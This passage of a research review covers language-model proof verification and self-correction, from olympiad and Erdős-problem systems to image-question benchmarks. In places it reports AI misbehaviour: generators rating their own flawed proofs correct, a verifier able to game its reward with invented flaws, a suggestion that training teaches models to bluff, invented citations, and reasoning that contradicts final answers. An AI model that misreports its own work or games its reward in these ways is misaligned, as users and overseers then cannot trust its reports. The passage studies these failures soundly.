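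Huang and Yang's procedure and the baselines probably used unequal amounts of compute. Huang and Yang ran their whole procedure "some number of times" on each problem, and each run takes at least seven model calls, even if the first solution passes every check. The grading also differed, since MathArena's graders marked the baselines, while the count of five correct solutions is Huang and Yang's own.

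The extra thinking in step 2 makes it harder still to attribute the gain to the checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, which Huang and Yang considered too few for a typical IMO problem. The model nearly always used them all on its first draft, and the drafts they looked at were poor. Step 2 gave it up to 32,768 more, and they saw clear improvement before the verifier ran. Best-of-32 gives a model 32 separate attempts, each of which may run out of tokens, while the pipeline lets one attempt continue. Some of the pipeline's gain over best-of-32 must come from this difference, but the comparison does not show how much.

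A later test by MathArena resolves the objection about grading. MathArena itself ran the published pipeline on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code was released. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% without it, which would have placed third and 92nd among the 434 human participants. The two setups still used unequal amounts of compute, but there is now little doubt about the size of the gain.

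The procedure needs a capable model, since the same five-approval rule did poorly with the 8B model that Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding an honest check

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs and then used its judgements to train a model that writes them. The work started from the observation that when the untrained generator wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws.

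The verifier lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians scored a set of model-written proofs on the same scale. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier earns

score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof a score of 0, even if the flaws it describes do not exist, which would make its critiques useless for revision. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier, which reads the critique and judges whether the reported problems are real and justify the score. Multiplying the score reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the critiques' average quality from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also supplied those quality ratings, so they partly measure how well the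 verifier learned to earn high ratings from it.

The generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of it, and earns

reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

The self-assessment's quality score is the product of the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis and a measure of how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's. A fatally flawed proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the generator identifies the flaw and describes it correctly, and 0 if it rates the proof as correct. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. As long as the verifier is right, the generator therefore gains nothing by overrating a proof, and it gets the highest reward by finding and fixing flaws before it finishes.

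As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new training examples. DeepSeek produced these by running the verifier many times on each new proof and using the meta-verifier to check the problems the verifier reported. A proof got a low score if enough confirmed critiques supported that score, and a score of 1 if no check found a real problem. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

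#### Searching with the trained model

For the hardest problems, the final model both wrote and checked the proofs. It began by writing 64 proofs and checking each one 64 times. In each round, the system took the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight critiques, preferring critiques that reported a problem. The model then wrote a revised proof from each proof-critique pair. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

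Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. It earned 73.8% of the points on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. All three contests had taken place before the model came out. Its proofs for the problems it solved passed all 64 checks, and when it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify real flaws in its proof.

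Shao and colleagues also tested simple revision on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, with up to eight versions of each proof. Allowing more versions raised average scores substantially. This evidence is weaker because the scores came from the final version of the verifier used to train the generator. Wu and Raghunathan showed that revisions can become more likely to pass a check without becoming more accurate.

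### NVIDIA's system at IMO 2026

The most detailed public account of such a loop comes from NVIDIA. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that officially entered IMO 2026 and scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. RedNote's model earned all 42 points that year, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. NVIDIA released the models, the code and the submitted proofs, and measured how often its verifiers were wrong.

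The system uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model: the general release, a version fine-tuned on proofs and critiques written by a DeepSeek model, and a version trained with reinforcement learning to write proofs. It has no access to tools or the internet.

1. Each version writes 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, for a total of 384. The prompts suggest different strategies, such as proving small lemmas first or looking for counterexamples.
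2. The fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions each judge every proof eight times, using DeepSeek's three-point scale. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it a 1.
3. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the best from all rounds so far. Each version revises each proof four times, with up to eight critiques in the prompt. This gives 192 new proofs, which go through the same check.
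4. The search stops at the end of the round in which a proof passes, or after eight rounds. If none has passed, the system keeps the highest-ranked proof.
5. A final panel of all three versions gives each remaining candidate 48 marks from 0 to 7, and the system submits the one with the highest average.

Official IMO graders marked the submissions. The table shows the round that produced each submitted proof and the computation used up to that point.

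| Problem | Points | Round | Tokens generated | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.6 million | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 million | 479 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 million | 241 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20 million | 43 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36 million | 77 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 million | 613 |

Three of the four complete solutions came from the first round, before any revision. On those problems, the verifier helped by picking a correct proof from hundreds of attempts. The other solution, to Problem 2, earned full marks only after a revision, and without its seven points the system would have missed gold.

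#### What revision added on the development problems

Moshkov and colleagues also tested the system on 30 development problems, 20 written for a new benchmark and 10 from recent competitions. A jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) graded each proof out of seven, for a maximum total of 210. The table shows the total score of the accepted proofs after each round, with their number in brackets. A single version working alone wrote 128 proofs per round and judged each up to 64 times.

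| Round | General release | Reinforcement-trained | Fine-tuned | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 (5) | 47 (7) | 70 (10) | 91 (13) |
| 2 | 72 (12) | 82 (12) | 98 (14) | 160 (23) |
| 3 | 93 (15) | 109 (16) | 112 (16) | 167 (24) |
| 4 | 114 (18) | 137 (20) | 126 (18) | 167 (24) |
| 5 | 128 (20) | 137 (20) | 140 (20) | 167 (24) |
| 6 | 142 (22) | 151 (22) | 147 (21) | 167 (25) |
| 7 | 142 (22) | 151 (22) | 147 (21) | 167 (25) |
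| 8 | 145 (23) | 152 (23) | 147 (21) | 167 (25) |
| 8, plus best unaccepted proofs | 162 | 180 | 165 | 188 |

The combined system made most of its improvement in a single round of revision, while the separate versions kept improving for longer. The general release improved slowly partly because Moshkov and colleagues chose some test problems that it had solved only after several rounds.

Each round also adds new attempts, so the table alone does not show that revision beats starting afresh. In another experiment, doubling the reinforcement-trained version's first attempts from 128 to 256 raised the number of accepted problems only from 13 to 14. In the table, the same version's first 128 revisions raised the number from 7 to 12. The two experiments used different acceptance rules, and the doubling experiment had fewer problems left to solve, so the comparison only suggests that revision works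 better.

Mixing models also helped. Adding 64 proofs by the fine-tuned version took about as much compute as doubling the other version's attempts. When the jury graded the top-ranked proof for every problem, the mixed set earned 159 points and the doubled set earned 139.

#### The verifier audit

Moshkov and colleagues compared different acceptance rules with the jury's marks on 300 proofs from the development run. They counted a proof as correct only if it got seven out of seven. The sample contains an unusually large share of difficult, highly rated proofs, so the rates can be used to compare rules but do not apply to proofs in general.

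| Judges | Full scores required | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-trained | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| General release and fine-tuned | 16 of 16 | 3.4% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement-trained and fine-tuned (used at the IMO) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| The same two | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
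| The same two | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The unanimous rule used at the IMO accepted 23 correct proofs and two wrong ones, and rejected 100 correct proofs. A rule allowing two dissenting judgments would have accepted about 27 more correct proofs and 28 more wrong ones.

Requiring unanimity rejects so many correct proofs because each one has to get full marks in all 16 judgments. If the judgments were independent, a correct proof that got full marks 90% of the time would pass 19% of the time, and one that got them 99% of the time would pass 85% of the time. Revising a correct proof to make it clearer can therefore help it pass.

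The system can tolerate these false rejects because it keeps the rejected proofs. It usually revises those with high average scores, and it can still submit them if no proof passes. In the last row of the development table, the best unaccepted proofs for five problems added 21 points. A false accept does more harm because it ends the search with a wrong proof, and the final panel can only choose among the candidates it receives.

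In the development run, for example, the 25th accepted proof arrived in round six, but the total stayed at 167, so the jury must have given it no points. The proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproves its answer. It had passed all 16 judgments, and it also passed eight more by the general release. The search on that problem then stopped with two rounds unused.

False rejects do little harm only while the system keeps the rejected proofs. Moshkov and colleagues tried to save computation by judging each first draft three times instead of 64 and revising only the top 32. For 44% of the problems that the full system had solved in later rounds, this shortcut would have discarded the draft that eventually led to the accepted proof. Of the 14 proofs that would have been lost this way, human reviewers found 13 fully correct. Moshkov and colleagues also tried giving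 the model lessons from all earlier proofs of a problem, or four different proofs to combine, but neither method solved more problems than revising one proof at a time.

#### The errors that every model missed

The system's internal scores totaled about 32 points at the end of the contest, two more than the official graders gave. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the submitted proofs earned one point each. The separate jury marked the proofs after the contest and also gave them about 32. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models share a blind spot, since random error in NVIDIA's verifier would not have led models from three other companies to the same overestimate.

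Two points on two proofs is a small sample. The system also kept searching on both problems until the deadline, which implies that neither proof had received unanimous approval. The models scored the proofs too high, but they did not certify them as correct. This overscoring is a more serious problem for the audit, which used the same jury to decide which proofs were right. If the jury and the verifier both missed a flaw in a proof, the audit would count that proof as a correct acceptance, so the true rate of false accepts could be above 1.1%.

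The search on Problem 6 continued after the contest. In round eight, after more than eight hours, it produced a proof that the internal verifier rated higher than the submitted one but still did not accept. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave it four points out of seven. The result on Problem 3 did not improve.

### From contest problems to research

An olympiad solution is a few pages long and uses standard school theorems, while a research proof may run to dozens of pages and depend on specialised results scattered through the literature. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) adapted the check-and-revise loop to research proofs with Aletheia, an agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model.

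Aletheia has a Generator, a Verifier and a Reviser. A solution that needs minor fixes goes to the Reviser, while a critically flawed one goes back to the Generator, which starts over (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*). If no solution passes within the limit, Aletheia reports failure.

The Verifier receives the finished solution without the thinking that produced it. Feng and colleagues found that this helps a model catch flaws it had missed. They suggest two possible explanations, that a long chain of thought can make a wrong conclusion look well supported or that training encourages models to bluff.

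On 30 olympiad-style problems, Aletheia scored 93%. Deep Think alone scored lower, even with more computation. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and over 82% of those solutions were correct. Human experts graded both tests. Feng and colleagues think a system that often declines to answer is more useful to mathematicians than one that solves slightly more problems, because experts have little time to check proofs.

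Citations are a new source of error at this level. Without a search engine, the model invented papers. After training with one, it mostly cited real papers but sometimes credited them with results they do not contain.

#### Seven hundred Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 run of Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Verifier passed 212 solutions, and mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them.

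- 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were valid proofs of something other than what Erdős had meant to ask, and often trivial.
- 13 correctly solved the intended problem. Nine of these solutions already existed in the literature, and four seemed to be new.

A verifier that works well on olympiad problems can still accept more wrong proofs than correct ones here, because so few of the attempts are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proofs are correct, and a verifier accepts all 50 and 10% of the rest. It then accepts 95 wrong proofs, so about a third of the proofs it accepts are correct, close to the share that Aletheia achieved.

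The 50 misdirected proofs are a different kind of failure. Some problems were published with errors in their wording, and others used terms with several accepted meanings. A verifier that interprets the problem the same way as the generator has no basis for rejecting the proof.

The experts sometimes disagreed too. Four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's original solution to Problem 1051, but the fifth rejected it because its only justification for one important step was "standard comparison theorems". The experts judged that none of the four new results would make a research paper on its own, although a generalisation of the solution to Problem 1051 later led to one.

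#### FirstProof and a research paper

Newer versions of Aletheia did better on FirstProof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' unpublished research. The questions were released in February 2026, and answers were due in just over a week. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent on different Gemini models. Both returned solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged at least one solution to each of the six correct, though only five of seven did so for Problem 8.

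That result depends on people choosing the better of two solutions. On its own, one version solved four problems and the other solved five. The failures had passed Aletheia's Verifier and a further review by Deep Think. On Problem 7, Deep Think classified one proof as fixable and revised it, but experts found the revised proof critically flawed because it used a counting rule without showing that the rule's conditions were met. The other version's correct proof of Problem 7 took about ten times as much computation as any earlier run, partly because it needed many more exchanges with the Verifier.

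Aletheia's best result without human help is a calculation in arithmetic geometry. Mathematicians had worked out some of the constants called eigenweights but did not know how to determine them all. Aletheia found a general method using techniques from another field, algebraic combinatorics. A human author wrote the paper, which Feng and colleagues classify as publishable research but not a major advance.

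### Proof checkers as external feedback

All of these systems use a language model to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. The alternative is to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which a small program checks every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement. This removes the false accepts that made unanimity necessary in NVIDIA's system, and gives the loop reliable external feedback.

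*Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean inside a revision loop. One model solves the problem in prose, another translates the problem and proposed answer into a Lean statement, and a third tries to prove it. When Lean rejects a proof, a judge decides whether the error is in the mathematics or the Lean code. Coding errors go back to the third model, and mathematical errors go back to the first, along with Lean's error message. In one AIME problem, this feedback led the first model to correct π⁷ to π⁶.

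The system verified answers to all 93 problems from three recent competitions. Leang and colleagues also report that it solved all six IMO 2026 problems with a reasoner of only 7 billion parameters, although larger models did the translation and judging. On difficult problems, revising attempts using Lean's feedback worked better than making independent ones.

They give a simple bound on how fast such a loop could work. If every failure rules out a fraction γ of the remaining candidate answers, the number of failures before success is at most

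log(number of candidates) / log(1 / (1 − γ)).

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If each failure ruled out half the remaining candidates, the loop would fail fewer than ten times. A bare "wrong" might rule out only one candidate. Leang and colleagues have not measured γ, so the bound explains why informative feedback matters but does not predict performance.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. A translation that drops a condition or adds a convenient assumption can lead to a valid proof of the wrong claim, much like Aletheia's 50 misdirected solutions. Magenta uses a language model to compare the statement with the question, so its guarantee depends partly on an informal check. Formal systems also have fewer results to build on, since only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes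 a formal search that resolved nine of 353 Erdős problems that people had already translated.

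## Does self-correction work when the question includes an image?

A critic can find the faults in a written proof from the text alone, but needs the image to fully check an answer about one, because the text contains only the model's account of what the image shows. The model can misread the image, or read it correctly and reason badly from it.

Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 46 units in May and 19 in June, and the question asks for the difference. One model reads both bars correctly but subtracts wrong and answers 37. Another misreads the May bar as 40, subtracts correctly and answers 21. The first model can catch its error by rereading its written steps, since 46 − 19 is 27. The second can't, because 40 − 19 is 21. To correct its answer, it has to look at the chart again and read the May bar correctly.

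In the usual self-correction loop, the image stays in the prompt when the model writes its critique, so the model can check its answer against the image, though it may not do so.

### Revision and voting on image questions

Ahmadpour and colleagues ran Self-Refine and several other methods on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about charts, diagrams and photographs. They tested two closed models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and three small open models.

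| Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mulberry-8B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80.1% | 64.5% | 68.2% | 59.7% | 63.0% |
| Chain of thought | 84.8% | 65.9% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| Majority vote | 84.4% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 73.5% |
| Best-of-N | 85.8% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| Self-Refine | 89.6% | 73.0% | 67.8% | 57.8% | 60.2% |

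These percentages all match whole numbers of right answers out of 211 questions, a small part of the 6,141 in MathVista. Assuming that total, Self-Refine gave Gemini 20 more right answers than answering directly and 10 more than chain of thought. For GPT-4o mini the gains were 18 and 15, but best-of-N came within one question of the same score. The three open models lost one, four and six answers with Self-Refine, too few to show that revision harmed them. The clearer result is that majority voting improved all three, by 22 to 24 answers each, while revision did not.

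Ahmadpour and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at criticising their own work. But a model's initial accuracy on the benchmark can't fully explain how much it improves, because GPT-4o mini started below Qwen2.5-VL and still gained far more.

On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, Self-Refine beat direct answers in all five models tested. Most of the reported percentages fit a sample of about 210 questions. Gemini rose from 61.0% to 67.6%, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku from 32.4% to 42.9%, and Mulberry from 28.6% to 38.1%, while Qwen and InternVL gained only one or two questions. All three open models did better with a single chain of thought than with Self-Refine, so Mulberry's gain may come from reasoning in steps rather than from correction. On the two closed models, Gemini and Claude, Self-Refine beat chain of thought by about six points each, but best-of-N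 with a Gemini model as verifier matched Self-Refine on Gemini and slightly beat it on Claude.

MMBench consists mostly of recognition tasks, such as identifying a scene or locating an object. On 162 of its questions, Qwen got 132 right with direct answers, 128 with chain of thought and 140 with a vote. Gemini got 128, 138 and 139. Ahmadpour and colleagues write that Self-Refine did slightly better than voting in a few categories, such as reading text in images. They reason that voting can't correct a misreading shared by every attempt, whereas revising lets the model look at the image again. This is plausible, but their MMBench tables contain no scores for Self-Refine.

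A larger test in *Sherlock* (Ding and Zhang, 2025) gives a more reliable picture of small open models. Three reasoning models, all built on the 11B version of Llama 3.2 Vision, reviewed their answers over three rounds on eight image benchmarks. Average scores barely changed for two of them, going from 63.2 to 63.0 for LLaVA-CoT and from 63.9 to 63.8 for an 11B version of Mulberry. LlamaV-o1 fell from 63.4 to 48.2, but Ding and Zhang attribute the drop to the format. LlamaV-o1 had learned to reason over a fixed series of turns, and the review prompt added a turn it had never seen in training.

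### Does the check use the image?

If a verifier uses the image, removing the image should make its verdicts worse. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) tested this on small vision-language models, most trained with reinforcement learning. Each model wrote four or eight answers to a question and then picked the best one, either with the image in the prompt or with only the question and the answers. The table shows accuracy when choosing among four answers on 754 geometry questions from GeoQA, for six models, all but Qwen2-VL-2B trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning.

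| Model | Single answer | Own pick, with image | Own pick, no image | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8% | 16.3% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9% | 28.9% | 28.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 44.2% |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2% | 27.5% | 31.6% | 46.4% |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3% | 44.3% | 46.2% | 52.1% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1% | 59.9% | 59.8% | 61.9% |

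Wu, Li and colleagues conclude that voting consistently beats self-verification and that the verifier does better without the image. The claim about voting is nearly right. Voting lost by two or three questions with two of the six models here, but it won every comparison with eight answers and every comparison on MathVista, often by more than ten points.

Their claim about the image is too strong. In this table, removing the image helped only the two VLAA-Thinker models. They ran 20 comparisons across the five models trained with reinforcement learning, both benchmarks, and both numbers of answers. The verifier did better without the image in ten, better with it in nine, and equally well in one. On average, the two versions differed by about a tenth of a percentage point. Such a small difference is still striking, because a verifier that checked the answers against the image should do much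 better when it can see it.

Part of the VLAA-Thinker models' poor performance probably comes from trouble following instructions rather than trouble processing the image. Wu, Li and colleagues noticed that these models tended to solve the question again when asked to choose among the answers. With four answers to choose from, the 3B model's choice was 16.7 points less accurate than its single answer.

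They also used a GPT-4o model to find responses in which a model backtracked or checked its work. Selected answers that included backtracking or checking were right between 28% and 66% of the time, depending on the model, which is close to the models' ordinary accuracy on GeoQA. The comparison is imperfect because a model may check itself more on questions it finds hard.

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) separates visual reflection, in which a model reconsiders what it saw, from verbal reflection, in which it reconsiders its reasoning. Verbal reflection became more common until about the middle of the chain of thought, while visual reflection declined as the chain went on, so late checks mostly went over the text. *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (2026) found the same preference for text in models that answer questions about video. Their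 reflections drew mainly on what they had already written, even where the video contradicted it, which the paper calls "text inertia".

This habit also shows up in the quality of critiques. *VISCO* (Wu, Ding et al., 2024) collected 1,645 answers from seven models to questions from 18 image datasets. Trained annotators marked each reasoning step as right or wrong and explained every error. Other models then tried to do the same. The critique score, from 0 to 100, is the geometric mean of how well a critique identifies wrong answers, identifies wrong steps, and explains the errors.

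| Critic | Reasoning tasks | Perception tasks |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 31.2 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.7 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4o | 55.7 | 46.8 |
| Human experts | 84.6 | 88.5 |

Perception was slightly easier than reasoning for people to criticise, but harder for the models. Wu, Ding and colleagues examined 100 faulty critiques by hand and found that even in the reasoning tasks, perception errors alone accounted for 38% of the failures, and a mixture of perception and reasoning errors for another 22%.

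All the critics marked fewer answers as wrong than the annotators did, and LLaVA-v1.6-34B rejected only 5.7%. In the 2023 text experiments, by contrast, instructing models to find problems led them to invent some. The critics also tended to treat every step after a mistake as wrong. In one case, a model rejected the fifth step of a solution because the fourth was wrong, although the fifth depended only on the third.

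### How much a good critique helps

*VISCO* also measured how well a model revises answers using a critique. Its measure, correction gain, is the share of wrong answers the revision fixes minus the share of right answers it breaks. This equals the fix rate plus the keep rate minus 1. The table compares revisions based on human critiques with revisions based on the model's own.

| Model | Human critique | Own critique |
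|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| InternVL2-76B | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 66.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 40.3 | −8.7 |

Nine of the 23 models that revised answers using their own critiques made the answers worse overall. Wu, Ding and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is writing the critique, and that models can correct most errors when given a good description of them.

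The human critiques make correction look easier than it is, because they include a verdict on the final answer. That verdict is an oracle label, and on a yes-or-no question it reveals the correct answer. Adding written explanations and a label for each step to the verdict improved the results further.

A positive correction gain doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because it doesn't account for how many answers were right to begin with. If a loop fixes 40% of wrong answers and breaks 15% of right ones, the gain is 25 points, but a model that starts at 90% accuracy falls to 80.5%. The figures for self-generated critiques don't quite measure self-correction, since most of the answers came from other models, whose mistakes a critic tends to catch more easily than its own.

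Ding and Zhang got a less encouraging result with critiques from other models. They gave LLaVA-CoT and VL-Rethinker, a model trained by reinforcement learning, critiques by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by Critic-V, a specialised critic. With either critic, accuracy on MathVista and on MMStar, a general image benchmark, stayed close to that of the direct answers or fell. The critiques may have been weak, or the models may have made little use of them. Ding and Zhang then trained a model to rewrite only the faulty part of its reasoning. Its accuracy did vary with the critic, which makes the second explanation more likely.

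### When the text is already wrong

If models rely more on their own text than on the image, an early mistake should be hard for them to correct. Ding and Zhang tested this by having a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, choose an influential step in the first half of a solution and make it wrong. The vision-language model then continued from that step with the image still in its prompt.

Accuracy dropped to about 25%. On the 1,000 MathVista questions, LLaVA-CoT wrote a word such as "wait", "however" or "check" after the error in 104 responses, 29 of which ended in the right answer. VL-Rethinker, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 94 responses, 60 of which ended in the right answer. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't make these signs of reflection more common, but VL-Rethinker's responses that contained them were about twice as likely to be right as LLaVA-CoT's.

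Counting words misses corrections that a model makes silently, so the 25% accuracy may include some of these as well as lucky guesses. Even so, recovery was far weaker than in the best text-only results. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, still solved about 90% of text problems after a planted error, but it could find many of those errors by rereading the question, whereas finding an error that contradicts a picture requires looking at the picture again.

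#### Misleading captions and false starts

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that other groups had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The questions were about simple things, such as counts and the positions of objects. Some came with a false caption, such as one that named the wrong side of an object as facing the camera. In other runs, the model's own chain of thought began with a false statement that pointed to a wrong option.

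Both changes lowered accuracy substantially. A false start especially hurt Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, which then gave the correct option a probability close to zero. Adding "But I think" after the false start restored much of that probability. The models evidently still had the information they needed, but they seldom went against the text unless prompted. Adding "Wait" had a similar effect on planted errors in text-only models.

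Some of the five models kept fairly high accuracy despite a false start, but not because they corrected it. Zhao, Shah and colleagues had another model compare the conclusion of each chain of thought with the final answer. Many right answers followed reasoning that supported a wrong one, and the models that best withstood misleading text had the most such mismatches. In the researchers' own training runs, reinforcement learning raised accuracy while agreement between reasoning and answer declined.

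The written reasoning may not matter much on these tasks. Zhao, Shah and colleagues also suppressed this reasoning by replacing it with an empty phrase. Across the five models and five datasets, accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 combinations, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. If answers depend so little on the reasoning, correcting it will often leave them unchanged.

### Errors of knowledge

A model can also read an image correctly, reason correctly and still fail because it doesn't know a fact. For example, it may recognise the moth in a picture but not know where that moth lives. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, used a series of tests to separate this kind of failure from the others in four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

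1. Recognition. The model answers whether the image shows the correct entity, by name, and whether it shows three others. It passes only with one yes and three noes.
2. The original question. If the model recognises the entity, its answer to the question counts as a success or as a failure of knowledge.
3. The question with the name included. After a failure, "What year was this actor born?" becomes "What year was Tom Cruise born?" If the model now succeeds, it had the fact but couldn't recall it from the picture. If it fails again, the fact is probably missing.

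In one case, a model failed the recognition test by mistaking China's Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City, and it placed the building in Beijing. In another, a model recognised a pale tussock moth but said the species comes from the East Coast of North America, when it comes from Asia and Europe.

The table shows the range across the four models, as a share of all questions. One set covers celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and the other covers plants and animals.

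| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks and so on | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Entity not recognised | 9–23% | 6–26% |
| Recognised, fact not recalled from the image | 14–21% | 13–21% |
| Recognised, fact missing | 37–38% | 51–64% |

The most common failure was a missing fact, which a model can't supply by rereading the text or looking at the image again. Vo and colleagues did not test self-correction, but it might fix errors in their middle category. If the draft names the actor, the model has that name in its prompt on the second pass and may recall a fact that it didn't recall from the picture alone. Earlier research that Vo and colleagues cite found that asking a model to name the entity first improves its answers.

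These proportions apply to questions chosen to require outside knowledge, and a chart or geometry benchmark would give different ones. The recognition test is also lenient, because confirming a name is easier than producing it. Some models that pass may only vaguely recognize what the image shows, so some errors that the table lists as failures of knowledge may be partly failures of vision.

Vo and colleagues then trained small classifiers to predict the type of failure from the model's internal activity before it answered. Depending on the prediction, GPT-5 repaired the image, identified the entity, rewrote the question or supplied a relevant fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, mostly because of the supplied facts. Such a fact may come close to stating the answer, so the gain shows the value of outside information and is weak evidence of what a model could do alone.

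### Frontier models in 2026

Most of the models tested so far are small, old or both. Tests on frontier models in 2026 covered only parts of the correction loop, and those models already have stronger successors. Still, the 2026 results differ in some respects from the earlier findings.

Frontier models are much harder to mislead. Zhao, Shah and colleagues repeated their tests on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. False captions and false starts lowered accuracy less than in the open models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up best on every dataset. The chains of thought also reached the same conclusions as the final answers far more often. The models often detected that a caption contradicted the image, but they resolved the conflict inconsistently. For example, one treated a cooler as the "bucket" mentioned in a false caption.

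The false-start results for the closed models are not fully comparable with the others. Outsiders cannot write the opening of these models' private reasoning, so Zhao, Shah and colleagues put the false statement in the prompt and told the model it must begin from it. Models tend to correct a mistake more readily in a user's message than in their own text, which would make the closed models look more robust than they are.

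#### Diagnosing an error

In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell what kind of mistake a solution contains. GPT-5 wrote 1,997 solutions to questions with images, and human experts checked them. Each solution contained exactly one error: a misreading of the image, a misunderstanding of the question, a wrong fact or formula, or a fault in the logic.

When told that a solution contained an error, Gemini 3 Pro named the type of error correctly in 66.7% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 64.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 61.0%. Guessing would score about 23%, and two groups of human experts scored 76% and 90%. When the models could also answer that there was no error, their scores fell by about five or six percentage points. Every solution in the benchmark was wrong, so it can't measure how often the models would reject correct reasoning.

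Shi and colleagues also measured how much diagnosing an error helps models answer correctly. Models answered 200 questions with no help, with the faulty solution in the prompt, with the wrong step in that solution marked, or with the type of error named. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Model | Question only | Faulty solution shown | Wrong step marked | Error type named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
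| Gemini 3 Pro | 162 | 165 | 168 | 181 |
| GPT-5.2 | 160 | 161 | 164 | 179 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 157 | 160 | 165 | 169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 146 | 148 | 151 | 153 |

Seeing a wrong solution did no harm, which fits the finding that strong models are hard to mislead. Marking the wrong step added only three to five right answers over showing the solution alone. Naming the type of error added 16 for Gemini and 18 for GPT-5.2. Knowing the type may help the model decide whether to look at the image again, after a misreading, or recheck the argument, after a logical fault.

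In a real loop, the model would have to supply this diagnosis itself, and it misjudges the error type more often on the questions it gets wrong, which are the ones that need correcting. GPT-5.2 answered 87.0% of questions correctly in a sample where it had identified the error type, and 71.5% in a sample where it had not. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 85.5% and 74.5%.

#### Looking again

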